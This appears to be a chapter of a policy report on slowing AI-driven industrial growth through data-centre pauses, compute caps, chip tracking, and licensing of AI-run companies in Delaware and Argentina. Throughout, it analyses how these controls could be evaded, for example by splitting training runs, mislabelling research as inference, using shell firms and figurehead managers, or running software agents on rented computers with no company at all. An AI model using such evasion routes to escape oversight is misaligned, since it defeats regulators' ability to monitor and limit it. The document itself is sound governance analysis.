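### Automated factories remain outside the rules

A rule about data centres does not limit factories. New York's order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, so the pause would not apply to a robot plant that used far more than 50 MW, even if the plant had its own computers inside.

The rule might still restrain factories indirectly if their robots depended on AI in distant data centres, but the limit would have to be very tight. If directing one robot takes a kilowatt of data-centre power, about what a single high-end AI chip uses, a centre just below New York's threshold could direct almost 50,000 robots. Existing centres could direct millions more if their owners found factory work more profitable than their present business.

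An electricity cap would apply directly to factories. Its advantage over the robot caps described earlier is that regulators would not need to define a robot, because meters record how much electricity each factory uses. If Binder is right that utility output is a good proxy for the size of an economy, energy use would also track the economic expansion a government wanted to limit. The main drawback is that a cap would also constrain other electricity users.

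### What the pauses are for

Many activists who fight data centres also dislike AI, but *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) finds that state bills almost never reflect this dislike. Legislators proposed almost 400 bills on data centres in a year. Of the 47 measures states had adopted by the end of July 2026, 16 imposed new rules on data centres, nine cut existing incentives and 12 involved collecting data or ordering studies.

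The motive for a pause affects how long it will last. If a state stops construction because households might pay for new power lines, it has no reason to keep the pause once developers agree to pay for them, even if the AI is as poorly supervised as before. Support for the pause could also disappear if a company moved its project to an empty desert, where it would bother few voters.

One federal AI bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would impose a nationwide pause on data-centre construction that could end only after Congress passed comprehensive AI safety laws and strong worker protections. Congress has not passed the bill.

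Turner Lee and West (2026), of the Brookings Institution, argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments need to hold the companies accountable, which a pause alone does not do. A company whose new site is on hold can still run its existing sites as it likes. Sanders answers that society needs time to understand what AI will do to jobs, privacy and children's mental health, and whether it threatens human survival.

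The two positions are compatible if a government uses the pause to write rules for supervising AI. The federal bill would force it to do so by making the end of the pause depend on those rules. New York's order has officials work on power lines, water and noise instead, so it will not produce such rules.

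## Limits on computing power

Because a pause on new data centres does not restrict existing ones, several researchers have proposed limits on computing itself. Most proposals treat training (creating or improving an AI model) differently from inference (running a finished model to answer questions or direct machines). The unit for both is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication on a chip. A limit can apply to the total number of operations or to their rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

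No government has adopted any of the four proposals below. The United States does restrict how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, under a rule that took effect in November 2026.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate it at almost no cost and send it abroad over the internet. But an advanced AI chip costs about $30,000, comes from a highly specialised factory and has to travel by truck or plane. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that large clusters of chips need big buildings and a lot of power, that owners can physically restrict access to them, and that computing power is easy to measure.

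The supply chain for AI chips also depends on very few companies. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, explains in "How to not build AGI," from *Keep the Future Human*, that ASML alone makes the machines that etch AI chips and that TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. With the cooperation of a handful of companies, a government could therefore track most new chips from the factory.

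Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure clusters in H100-equivalents, the unit Plan A uses for its chip permits. They think a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hundred H100s draw roughly 100 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply.

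### A ceiling on each training run

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty between the United States, China and other countries would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both then have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

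The ceiling is low compared with the computing power already used to train many models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Developers had published the weights (the numbers learned in training and needed to run a model) of many of these models. Published weights cannot be recalled by treaty, so the draft would instead ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train older models further.

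A limit on hardware supports the limit on training. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at half its top speed could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but it would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

A developer could try to describe one long training run as a hundred short ones, each just under 10^22 FLOP, and report none of them. To prevent this, inspectors would have to add up all the computation used to train a model and any model it was built from. The draft also lets its technical authority exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe. A robot maker could ask for the same exemption, and a model trained under it might turn out to be good at much more than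 controlling robots.

Better training methods weaken the ceiling even if everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take only 10^24 FLOP in four years. The hardware limit would also have to fall to keep pace, from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, a measure Scher and colleagues call controversial but necessary. Without it, they expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

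### A yearly budget for research

Final training runs use only about a tenth of an AI company's research and development computing, according to an estimate used in Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* The estimate is based mainly on one company in one year. If it is roughly right, a cap on training runs would not limit most research computing, including the experiments companies use to find more efficient methods.

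Calero would cap the total computation each company may use for research in a year, measured in FLOP and including failed experiments. A tax would begin below the cap and rise as the company approached it. If the cap were 100 units, for example, a company might pay nothing on the first 50, a low rate on the next 25 and a high rate on the rest, so small developers would owe nothing. A separate limit on the size of each training run would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model. Companies that showed they could manage faster progress safely would get a larger allowance.

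The regulator would rely largely on records that companies already keep because computing is so expensive. As a rough check, it could subtract the computing used to serve customers from the company's total. Calero admits that a dishonest company could defeat this check by recording research as inference. The two can look identical, since an AI agent that designs experiments for its developer and one that writes software for a bank may run the same model on the same chips.

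Calero proposes counting any computing that a company controls and whose results help its research. An auditor would then have to judge what each job was for, which a meter on a chip cannot show. The ceiling on training runs limits the damage from mislabelling, because a large training run is harder to disguise than thousands of small jobs. As with a cap on robots, the regulator would also have to count related firms together. The cap has a drawback even if companies comply honestly, because it slows only the leading ones and lets others catch up.

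### Required shares of computing power

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes regulating how AI companies divide their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause, although companies could stockpile training data beforehand and engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

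Auditors with the same access as employees would check the shares. They would check that the company had published the code and results of its safety research, apart from approved exceptions, because the group considers it too hard for a regulator to decide whether each experiment served safety. A company that labelled ordinary research as safety research would bear the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. But researchers might avoid testing the company's best methods for fear of giving them away, so the group would start with a safety share of about 5% and adjust the rules before raising it.

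The customers' share is easier to abuse. A developer could pay an outside firm to run the developer's model, produce training data and send it back, and this would count as service to a customer. The developer could also train new models on real customers' queries. The proposal forbids companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, but auditors would still need to know what the outside firm did with its results.

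Under a fixed share, the amount of research a company may do grows with its computing power. If its total doubles every year, the 5% it may spend on more capable models doubles too, and after a little more than four years that 5% would equal everything the company had at the start. Calero's cap would not rise unless the regulator raised it, which makes it the stronger limit in an economy where automated factories produce chips. A fixed share also creates a large overhang, because a company released from the rule could increase its research up to 20-fold by reassigning chips it already owns.

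The AI Futures Project acknowledges that most of the delay from a constant share comes early, when delay is less valuable. It would eventually prefer that outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates and that the government limit it, perhaps to a 1% chance of catastrophe a month. It still sees an advantage in shares, because violations are easier to prove and a government cannot easily use a uniform percentage to punish one company.

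### A limit on how fast models run

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes limits on both training and inference. He would allow at most 10^27 FLOP in total for the computing behind any AI output, including training. He describes this as more than any model had used when he wrote in 2025. The limit is a thousand times higher than the MIRI draft's. If methods improved threefold each year, then in a little over six years a model trained at the MIRI draft's limit would match one trained with 10^27 FLOP today.

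Aguirre's second limit would bar any AI system from running faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the full power of 100,000 H100s. Companies would have to report any model that used more than 10^25 FLOP in total or ran faster than 10^18 FLOP/s. They would submit quarterly estimates at first, and later figures that the chips had signed with secret keys to make them hard to forge. Chips could also enforce the limit by stopping after a licensed number of operations until they received new permission.

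The speed limit depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre includes connected models and the software around them, but an operator could claim that a large system was a thousand separate ones exchanging messages. If a regulator instead treated every exchange of messages as a connection, most of the internet would count as one system.

### What these limits do to factories

A ceiling on the computing power used to train AI models would not stop a factory from doubling its number of robots, because the factory could run the same model on twice as many chips. The ceiling might delay the industrial explosion if governments imposed it before any model could run a factory without people. If they imposed it afterwards, it would mainly slow later improvements, such as production methods redesigned for cheap labour.

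The table shows how each proposal would affect a company that wanted more robots with the same software. It is based on a guess that one robot needs the full computing power of one H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s, which could be far too high.

| Limit | Effect on adding robots that run an existing model |
|---|---|
| MIRI draft's training ceiling | None |
| Calero's research cap | None, unless robot operation also serves research |
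| AI Futures Project's shares | Could make robots cheaper to run |
| Aguirre's speed limit | Stops at 100,000 robots if they form one system; no effect if each robot is separate |

Requiring AI companies to use a set share of their chips for outside customers could speed up industrial expansion, because robot makers are outside customers too. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 400,000 of them to serve customers. A 70% requirement would shift another 300,000 chips to serving customers, enough to direct 300,000 more robots. The company would have to find buyers for the extra computing, so the price of computing would probably fall. A government that wanted to slow both AI research and industry would have to combine the requirement with a limit on robots or factories.

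A limit on the total computing used for inference would affect factories directly, but it would have to tighten continually. If each year the permitted total grew by 25% and engineers cut the computing each robot needed by a third, the number of robots could grow by 87.5% a year and double in 13 months.

Limiting inference, or the running of trained models, would also be more intrusive than limiting training. Large training runs are few and happen at a small number of sites, whereas millions of people and businesses run models every day. Scher and colleagues would rather stop training early, because they expect controls on inference to require more invasive measures once a dangerous model exists.

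Calero proposes a tax on inference that rises with the model's ability, to slow job losses. The proposal assumes that the most capable models replace the most workers. This may not hold in factories, because an older model, which would be taxed little, could be good enough to run a warehouse robot. Like a tax on chips, even a high tax on inference might do little to slow expansion, because computing is only a small part of the cost.

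### Registering and locating chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating AI chips as the first step, because inspectors cannot check how a company uses chips they do not know about. If governments could account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that each was being used harmlessly, they could be confident that nobody was secretly developing a dangerous model. Better security features on the chips might later remove the need to know where they are.

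The MIRI draft would give countries 120 days to register their clusters and require an update at least every 90 days. Owners would announce each transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as scrap. If the number of chips doubled every year, it would grow by 26% before the first register was due and by 19% between updates. Inspectors would therefore depend on transfer notices and monitoring at chip factories to keep the count current.

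A chip can help prove its location by answering a signed message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after a time *t* is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. If a station in Singapore receives an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the network may have caused the delay. The test also fails if a smuggler can extract the chip's secret key and use it elsewhere.

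The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to detect smuggled chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company declarations and location signals as the options. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them.

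Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act's March version calls for "periodic" inspections and gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. Owners could move illegal chips before an expected visit. Her criticism of the inspections is sound, though the government could choose location signals instead.

The bill was close to a vote in early December 2026. Faisal reported on 4 December, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had endorsed such measures for the first time the day before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

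Location alone does not show what a chip is doing. A registered chip in an approved building could still be used for a forbidden training run or to control robots that exceed a cap.

### Chips inside robots and published models

Robots that carry their own chips would complicate a register. If each had a quarter of the power of an H100, a factory with 65 robots would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The draft counts chips at the same site as one cluster, so read literally it would turn many ordinary factories into declared facilities. Inspectors would then know how many robots each factory had, which would help them enforce a cap on robot numbers. The draft itself would not limit those numbers, because it permits people to run existing models.

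Most robots scattered across farms, shops and building sites would escape registration, yet a million of them would have as much computing power as 250,000 H100s. Their owner could try to use them for training while they recharged. Even if slow connections wasted 90% of their capacity, they could reach the 10^24 ceiling in about 11 hours. The connections might make such training impossible with present methods, but a regulator could not safely ignore robots just because each had only a small chip.

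A factory owner can download an open-weight model, one whose developers have published the weights, and run it on the factory's own chips without dealing with an AI company. If such a model were good enough to direct robots, neither a ceiling on training nor an auditor at the company that made it could stop its use. Calero concedes that open-weight models also limit how high a tax on inference could be, since customers would switch to them if the tax rose too far. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety rules and would assume that users will remove whatever safeguards they can. That might prevent future releases, but only limits on hardware would affect models that people had already downloaded.

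### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has progressively restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November 2026 to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions.

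The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a centre changes its customers after it receives the chips. Centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule is formally provisional, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

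"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has 15,840 units under the MIRI draft's definition, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That many chips would use less than a megawatt, far below the 50 MW at which New York's pause on data centres begins.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of smuggling. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports, and that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so customers have a reason to describe other work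 as recommendations.

An earlier rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), allows licensed exports of certain chips to China only up to half the volume of the same product sold in the United States. Because this limit rises in proportion to American sales, the rule protects an American lead without holding either country to a particular rate of growth.

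Neither rule is meant to slow industry, and American companies can still buy or rent as many chips as they can afford. But the November rule restricts inference as well as training, because it counts the computing power a data centre supplies to companies covered by the rule. A Chinese manufacturer that directed its robots from a data centre in Malaysia could lose access even if it never trained a model.

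The manufacturer might avoid the threshold by spreading its work across several data centres. BIS adds up their computing power only if they are linked to share resources and work as one. Ten unconnected centres could each provide the equivalent of 700 H100s, or 7,000 in all, without any passing the limit. Unconnected centres would be of little use for a large training run, which needs fast connections between chips. A manufacturer could divide its work more easily, by assigning each factory to a different centre, because robots in one city rarely need an immediate response from a computer that directs robots in another.

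## Licensing firms run by AI

A licence would restrict an automated manufacturer itself, while limits on electricity and chips restrict what it can buy. Officials in Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws for companies run by AI, mainly to attract them. Delaware's draft contains most of what a stricter licence would need, although neither draft is meant to slow growth.

### A gap in company law

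Company law is written for companies run by people. Directors owe duties to the company, and a court can fine, disqualify or imprison them. But the law may not require a human to be in charge. In 2023, John Nay, who founded the legal software company Norm Ai, argued in the journal *Science* that nothing in the law of several US states clearly prevents an AI agent (a program that acts by itself to reach a goal) from operating a company without a human. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described one way to do this: someone sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its last member. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this arrangement.

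So far, AI agents have usually worked inside ordinary companies. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. Pablo Serdán, an Argentine lawyer quoted in Pollio's *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’* (2026), says such agents always exist within a company with human owners.

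According to Morrison Foerster, a Delaware act that took effect in April 2026 bars any non-human entity, including an AI agent, from holding a licence as a nurse or physician. The state may soon let AI manage companies, however.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

In July 2026, Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, announced a new type of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose legally recognised manager would be an AI agent. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that a legal identity makes an autonomous system easier to trace and sue. AICs would operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme that exempts selected firms from some rules while officials watch them.

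The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, sets out the detailed terms. A committee would decide who may take part. Its ten voting members would include the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission, and lawyers and AI specialists appointed by the governor. Each applicant would have to describe the risks, explain how it would wind the business down, and swear that it can shut off its AI agent. It could also ask for exemptions from state rules, but the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. The committee would have 30 days to decide, or 60 if it extended the deadline, and a rejected applicant could not appeal.

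Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. During the trial, the responsible member would always be another legal entity, such as an ordinary company, because only an entity can apply to the sandbox and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member more broadly, as "a person or an entity". The member would have to name a person as its contact, but the draft does not make that person liable for the AIC's debts.

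The secretary of state would set a minimum amount of capital. The AIC would have to hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets, and its total assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than that amount. If the minimum were $1 million and an AIC owed $4 million, it would need more than $5 million in assets, including at least $1 million in cash or similar assets. If the AIC fell short, the member would have to add money, and creditors could sue to make the member pay.

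In return, the draft protects the member from liability for what the AI does. The member could lose this protection if the AIC was short of capital at the time, and it would not cover fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Members would also remain liable under other laws for their own conduct, so a member that carelessly set up a dangerous system might still have to pay.

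The AI agent would have to document every action in a signed record. The member would have to keep the company's records for at least two years after the trial and show them to officials on request. Suing software is difficult because many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended. The draft therefore presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The draft also exempts records submitted to the regulators from the state's freedom of information law, so much of the evidence would stay out of public view.

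Before doing business with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its registration number, its liability protection, the date on which its trial ends and how to complain. It would also have to state that Delaware does not endorse it. Read literally, the draft allows AICs to deal only with other organisations, because it requires them to test their services on "counterparties", which it defines as entities.

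The official who administers the programme, either the secretary of state or a deputy, could suspend an AIC or order its dissolution immediately if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the member was about to break the law or harm the state's interests. The member could appeal only to the committee. A creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general could also ask Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, to dissolve an AIC.

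An AIC could run any lawful business except a bank. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, asked the draft's main author, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could operate a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", but added that he did not think a company would do so in practice.

The programme would end after 30 months, and no single trial could last more than 24. The draft sets no limit on an AIC's size, so one that doubled every year could grow fourfold during a 24-month trial.

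### Doubts about Delaware's plan

Law professors have focused on liability. Andrew Baker of UC Berkeley thinks the protection for owners is too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia, who sees no overall plan for handling harm these companies might cause. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that Delaware is trying to define who is liable, not to remove liability.

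The regulator's independence is another weak point. The secretary of state would chair the committee, appoint two of its members, set the minimum capital and control the administrator. Her department also benefits from new registrations, and she told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". She is designing the programme with Norm Ai, and her department would not tell WHYY whether the state was paying the company. The chief justice would also have a conflict, because the Delaware Supreme Court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, which would decide disputes over AICs.

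On 26 October 2026, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on the plan, including any safety assessments. He warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting such state programmes. Quinn reports that the bill was still a draft on 19 November. Delaware's lawmakers were expected to consider it after returning in January 2027.

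### Argentina's non-human corporations

Argentina's government sent its Congress a more ambitious bill in May 2026. It would replace the country's 1972 companies law and create a permanent category of non-human corporations, in which human shareholders would be optional. Officials present the bill as part of a plan to leave AI unregulated and use low taxes to attract technology companies.

The most autonomous form would be a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which records its operations on a blockchain and follows rules written in code. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that even this form would need people. A human representative would sign whatever legally requires a person's signature. A human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. If money-laundering rules applied,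 the company would also need a human compliance officer.

The promoter's liability applies to the start of the company's life, so it is less strict than it looks. If a factory began with ten robots and had 10,000 five years later, nearly everyone it might harm would have a claim that arose after its formation.

The bill also provides for an "automated company", which would use AI without the DAO's blockchain structure. Accounts differ on how much responsibility people would have for it. Legal commentary cited by The Next Web suggests that a director who sets up or supervises an AI system would remain answerable for it. Serdán told Pollio that the bill would give an AI agent limited liability without requiring a human behind it. He objects that a victim could recover only what the company owned and that an algorithm cannot go to prison. The bill protects the company's code from inspection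 unless a court orders otherwise, so a victim would have to sue to find out what went wrong. Delaware's signed log would be more useful to that victim if a court could obtain it.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argues, much as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do, that a defined legal category gives regulators a named company to pursue, whereas AI is otherwise hard to hold responsible. This is a good reason to register autonomous firms, but registration alone does not ensure that a company can pay damages or that the state has enough inspectors to supervise it.

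The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the plan removes the accountable human that company law is meant to provide. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. The example is a strong warning about companies that escape state control, but it does little to show that human managers are a safeguard, because people ran that company.

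Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, objects that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. He worries that people will start to treat software as a person with rights. A legislature could address this concern by giving duties and assets to the company but no rights to the software, as Delaware's draft largely does.

The Argentine bill has moved slowly. Deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger defended it before a Senate committee in June, according to Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026). Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reports that the committee took it up again on 11 August despite criticism. Specialists then gave the committee conflicting opinions, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). That month, the government decided to amend the bill while it was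 still in the Senate. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the main change would concern automated companies.

### An AI law firm with a licence

The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which authorises law firms in England and Wales, has already licensed a firm built around AI under existing law. In May 2025 it announced that it had approved Garfield.Law, which uses a language model to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court.

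The software drafts letters and court documents, but it takes no step without the client's approval. It is not allowed to suggest precedents, because language models sometimes generate fake ones. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance like any other.

Garfield.Law is not fully autonomous, but the regulator's method would suit a firm that was. The regulator identified the task the software performed least reliably and excluded it from the licence. It did not limit the number of cases the firm may take. Client approval slows each case, but many clients can approve steps at the same time.

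### A licence that would limit growth

None of these licences would restrain an industrial explosion. A stricter one could combine parts that already exist in law or in a published draft. The combination below is illustrative, and no legislature has proposed it.

| Condition | Existing part | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Delaware's statement of purpose | It would list the firm's sites, products and number of robots |
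| Size steps | The Federal Reserve's freeze on Wells Fargo | It would apply to every firm from the start, not only after misconduct |
| Renewal | Delaware's 24-month trials | The licence would run out at a certain size as well as on a certain date |
| Capital | Delaware's minimum capital | The amount would rise with each robot |
| Revocation | Delaware's power of immediate suspension | The firm would have to stop expanding at once |

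A firm might start with a licence for 100 robots. At each renewal, the limit would double if the firm showed that its controls had worked. The firm would need ten renewals to exceed 100,000 robots.

Basing licence renewal on a firm's size works better than basing it on fixed intervals. With a 24-month licence, a firm that doubled every year would be four times as large at its next review, and one that doubled every six months would be 16 times as large. If the licence instead expired each time a firm doubled in size, neither firm could more than double between reviews.

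The firm might be able to keep growing while it waited for a decision. If it could apply on reaching three-quarters of its limit, a firm that doubled in size every year would have about five months before it reached the limit, so a regulator that met Delaware's deadline of 30 to 60 days would not delay it. If the regulator found a problem, the firm would stay at its present size until it had fixed it, much as Wells Fargo did.

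As in that case, slow supervision would delay growth. Suppose there are 1,000 licensed firms and the regulator can carry out 200 reviews a year. Each firm would get a review every five years on average, so it couldn't double more often than that. The regulator could speed up growth by hiring more reviewers and paying them from application fees, which Delaware's draft sets to cover the cost of the programme.

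That would give firms a strong reason to demand quick reviews. The worst concession would be a rule that treats an application as approved if the regulator misses its deadline, because firms could then grow by overwhelming the regulator with paperwork. The law should state that firms must wait for an answer. Reviewers would also need to examine each larger factory more thoroughly, because the same number of reviews would otherwise provide less supervision per robot as factories grew.

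Required capital would have to rise with size too. With a fixed minimum of $1 million, a firm would have $10,000 in reserve per robot if it had 100 robots, but only $100 per robot if it had 10,000. Delaware's draft partly allows for this by also requiring "sufficient capital for the businesses in which it is engaged", but a fixed sum per robot would be easier to enforce.

A required cash reserve would slow growth a little. If a firm had to hold cash worth a fifth of its plant, every $100 of expansion would require $120, so a doubling time of one year would become about 14 months. More importantly, the reserve would make owners pay for accidents whose costs might otherwise fall on the victims, though it would do little about a disaster too large for any firm to pay for.

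Revoking a licence is harder for a factory than for a trading program. Under Delaware's draft, a dissolved AIC may keep operating for a reasonable time to get a good price for its assets. If a factory that doubled every year kept expanding through six months of winding up, it would end 41% larger. A growth licence would need to ban expansion from the first day of winding up and name somebody able to run the plant safely until it closed. Delaware's draft would have the member manage an AIC that had lost its AI agent, but if the member were a holding company with one human representative, it could hardly take over 10,000 robots.

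Regulators also hesitate to close a company that many customers depend on. Licensing firms in size steps would help by exposing bad management while a firm is still small. Once a firm has grown, regulators could more credibly threaten to freeze it at its current size than to close it.

### Shell companies, figureheads and software without a company

An owner could try to avoid reviews by setting up many small companies. Delaware's draft forbids one AIC to own another, but it does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary company that owns another AIC. It also does not limit how many AICs one member may have, as long as each passes its own review. The committee could refuse suspicious applications, but it would need to know who was behind them, and the draft does not specifically require applicants to name the owners of a member company.

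One useful check in the draft is that every AIC would need a registered agent, a business that receives legal documents on its behalf. The agent would have to keep a staffed office in Delaware, serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs, and follow state rules for verifying the identity of its contacts. A growth licence could require agents to verify the ultimate owners as well, and count all the robots those owners control towards one limit. Owners who used relatives or paid strangers as fronts would still be hard to catch.

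Human figureheads are a bigger loophole. Delaware's draft defines an AI agent as software that works "without routine human supervision or intervention", so a company could appoint a human manager to approve whatever the AI recommends and remain an ordinary limited liability company. Its owners would still have considerable protection from its debts, and the company wouldn't have to keep the signed log or meet the capital requirement. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join the sandbox, but a voluntary licence that also limited growth would attract hardly anyone.

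The licence would therefore have to be compulsory and depend on what a firm does. For example, the law could require any company that operates more than 100 robots to hold one, whether or not it has a human manager. A firm would then gain nothing by appointing a figurehead, and courts would not have to decide how much supervision counts as routine. But conventional manufacturers with many robots would also need licences, unless the law exempted plants that still depended on large numbers of workers.

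A software agent might also operate without any company. If somebody gave it cryptocurrency and let it run on rented computers, it could trade or sell services without registering anywhere. Running a factory that way would be much harder, because a plant needs land, a power connection and insurance. The law could forbid landlords and utilities from serving an automated plant without a valid licence number, and treat whoever held the lease as the operator. Delaware's draft would already require AICs to give their registration number to the organisations they deal with.

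### Competition for registrations

A company can usually register in one American state and do business in all of them. Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. These businesses pay the state more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue.

This income gives Delaware a reason to make its terms attractive. In April 2026, the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox plan. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax whatever its size, so the state would earn more if an owner split one large company into many small ones.

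Other places are competing for similar businesses. Wyoming passed a law to attract DAOs in 2021, and the Marshall Islands recognised them in 2022, according to Pollio. The Cayman Islands and the Bahamas offer a type of foundation that can serve as a DAO's legal shell. If Delaware added size steps and rising capital requirements to its company law, a firm could register in one of these places instead. The Delaware General Assembly draft could let such firms back in, because it allows the committee to recognise companies authorised elsewhere. A federal licence would end the competition among American states, but other countries could still compete for these firms.

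Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez conclude that prohibition would fail because autonomous businesses would move offshore and onto anonymous networks "beyond the reach of any court". That is a serious risk for a program that trades shares or writes software, since its operator can change its legal jurisdiction without moving anything else. But their own plan does not apply this argument consistently, because it excludes banking, which would be pointless if every ban merely drove AI businesses abroad.

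The argument is much weaker for factories. A manufacturer can register in the Marshall Islands in a few days, but if its plant is in Ohio, American inspectors can enter the building and cut off its electricity. The country where the plant stands can require a licence from whoever operates it, wherever the company is registered. England does this with law firms by requiring even foreign companies to have authorisation to conduct litigation in English courts. A licence to operate a plant would therefore be much harder to avoid than a condition in company law.

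A strict licence could still lead firms to build their next factories abroad, as Chinese aluminium producers did when they reached the cap at home. But some would accept the licence to stay close to American customers, suppliers or cheap power. The risk of losing factories is also an argument for generous early steps. A firm with 100 robots and a good safety record would have little reason to leave if it could expect permission for 200 within two months.

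## Human officers with real authority

Some laws require human officers with real authority, rather than figureheads who sign whatever an AI recommends. Such officers could stop dangerous decisions. They might also slow growth, because a plant that needs a qualified person's approval to expand has to wait for that person.

### What an officer needs

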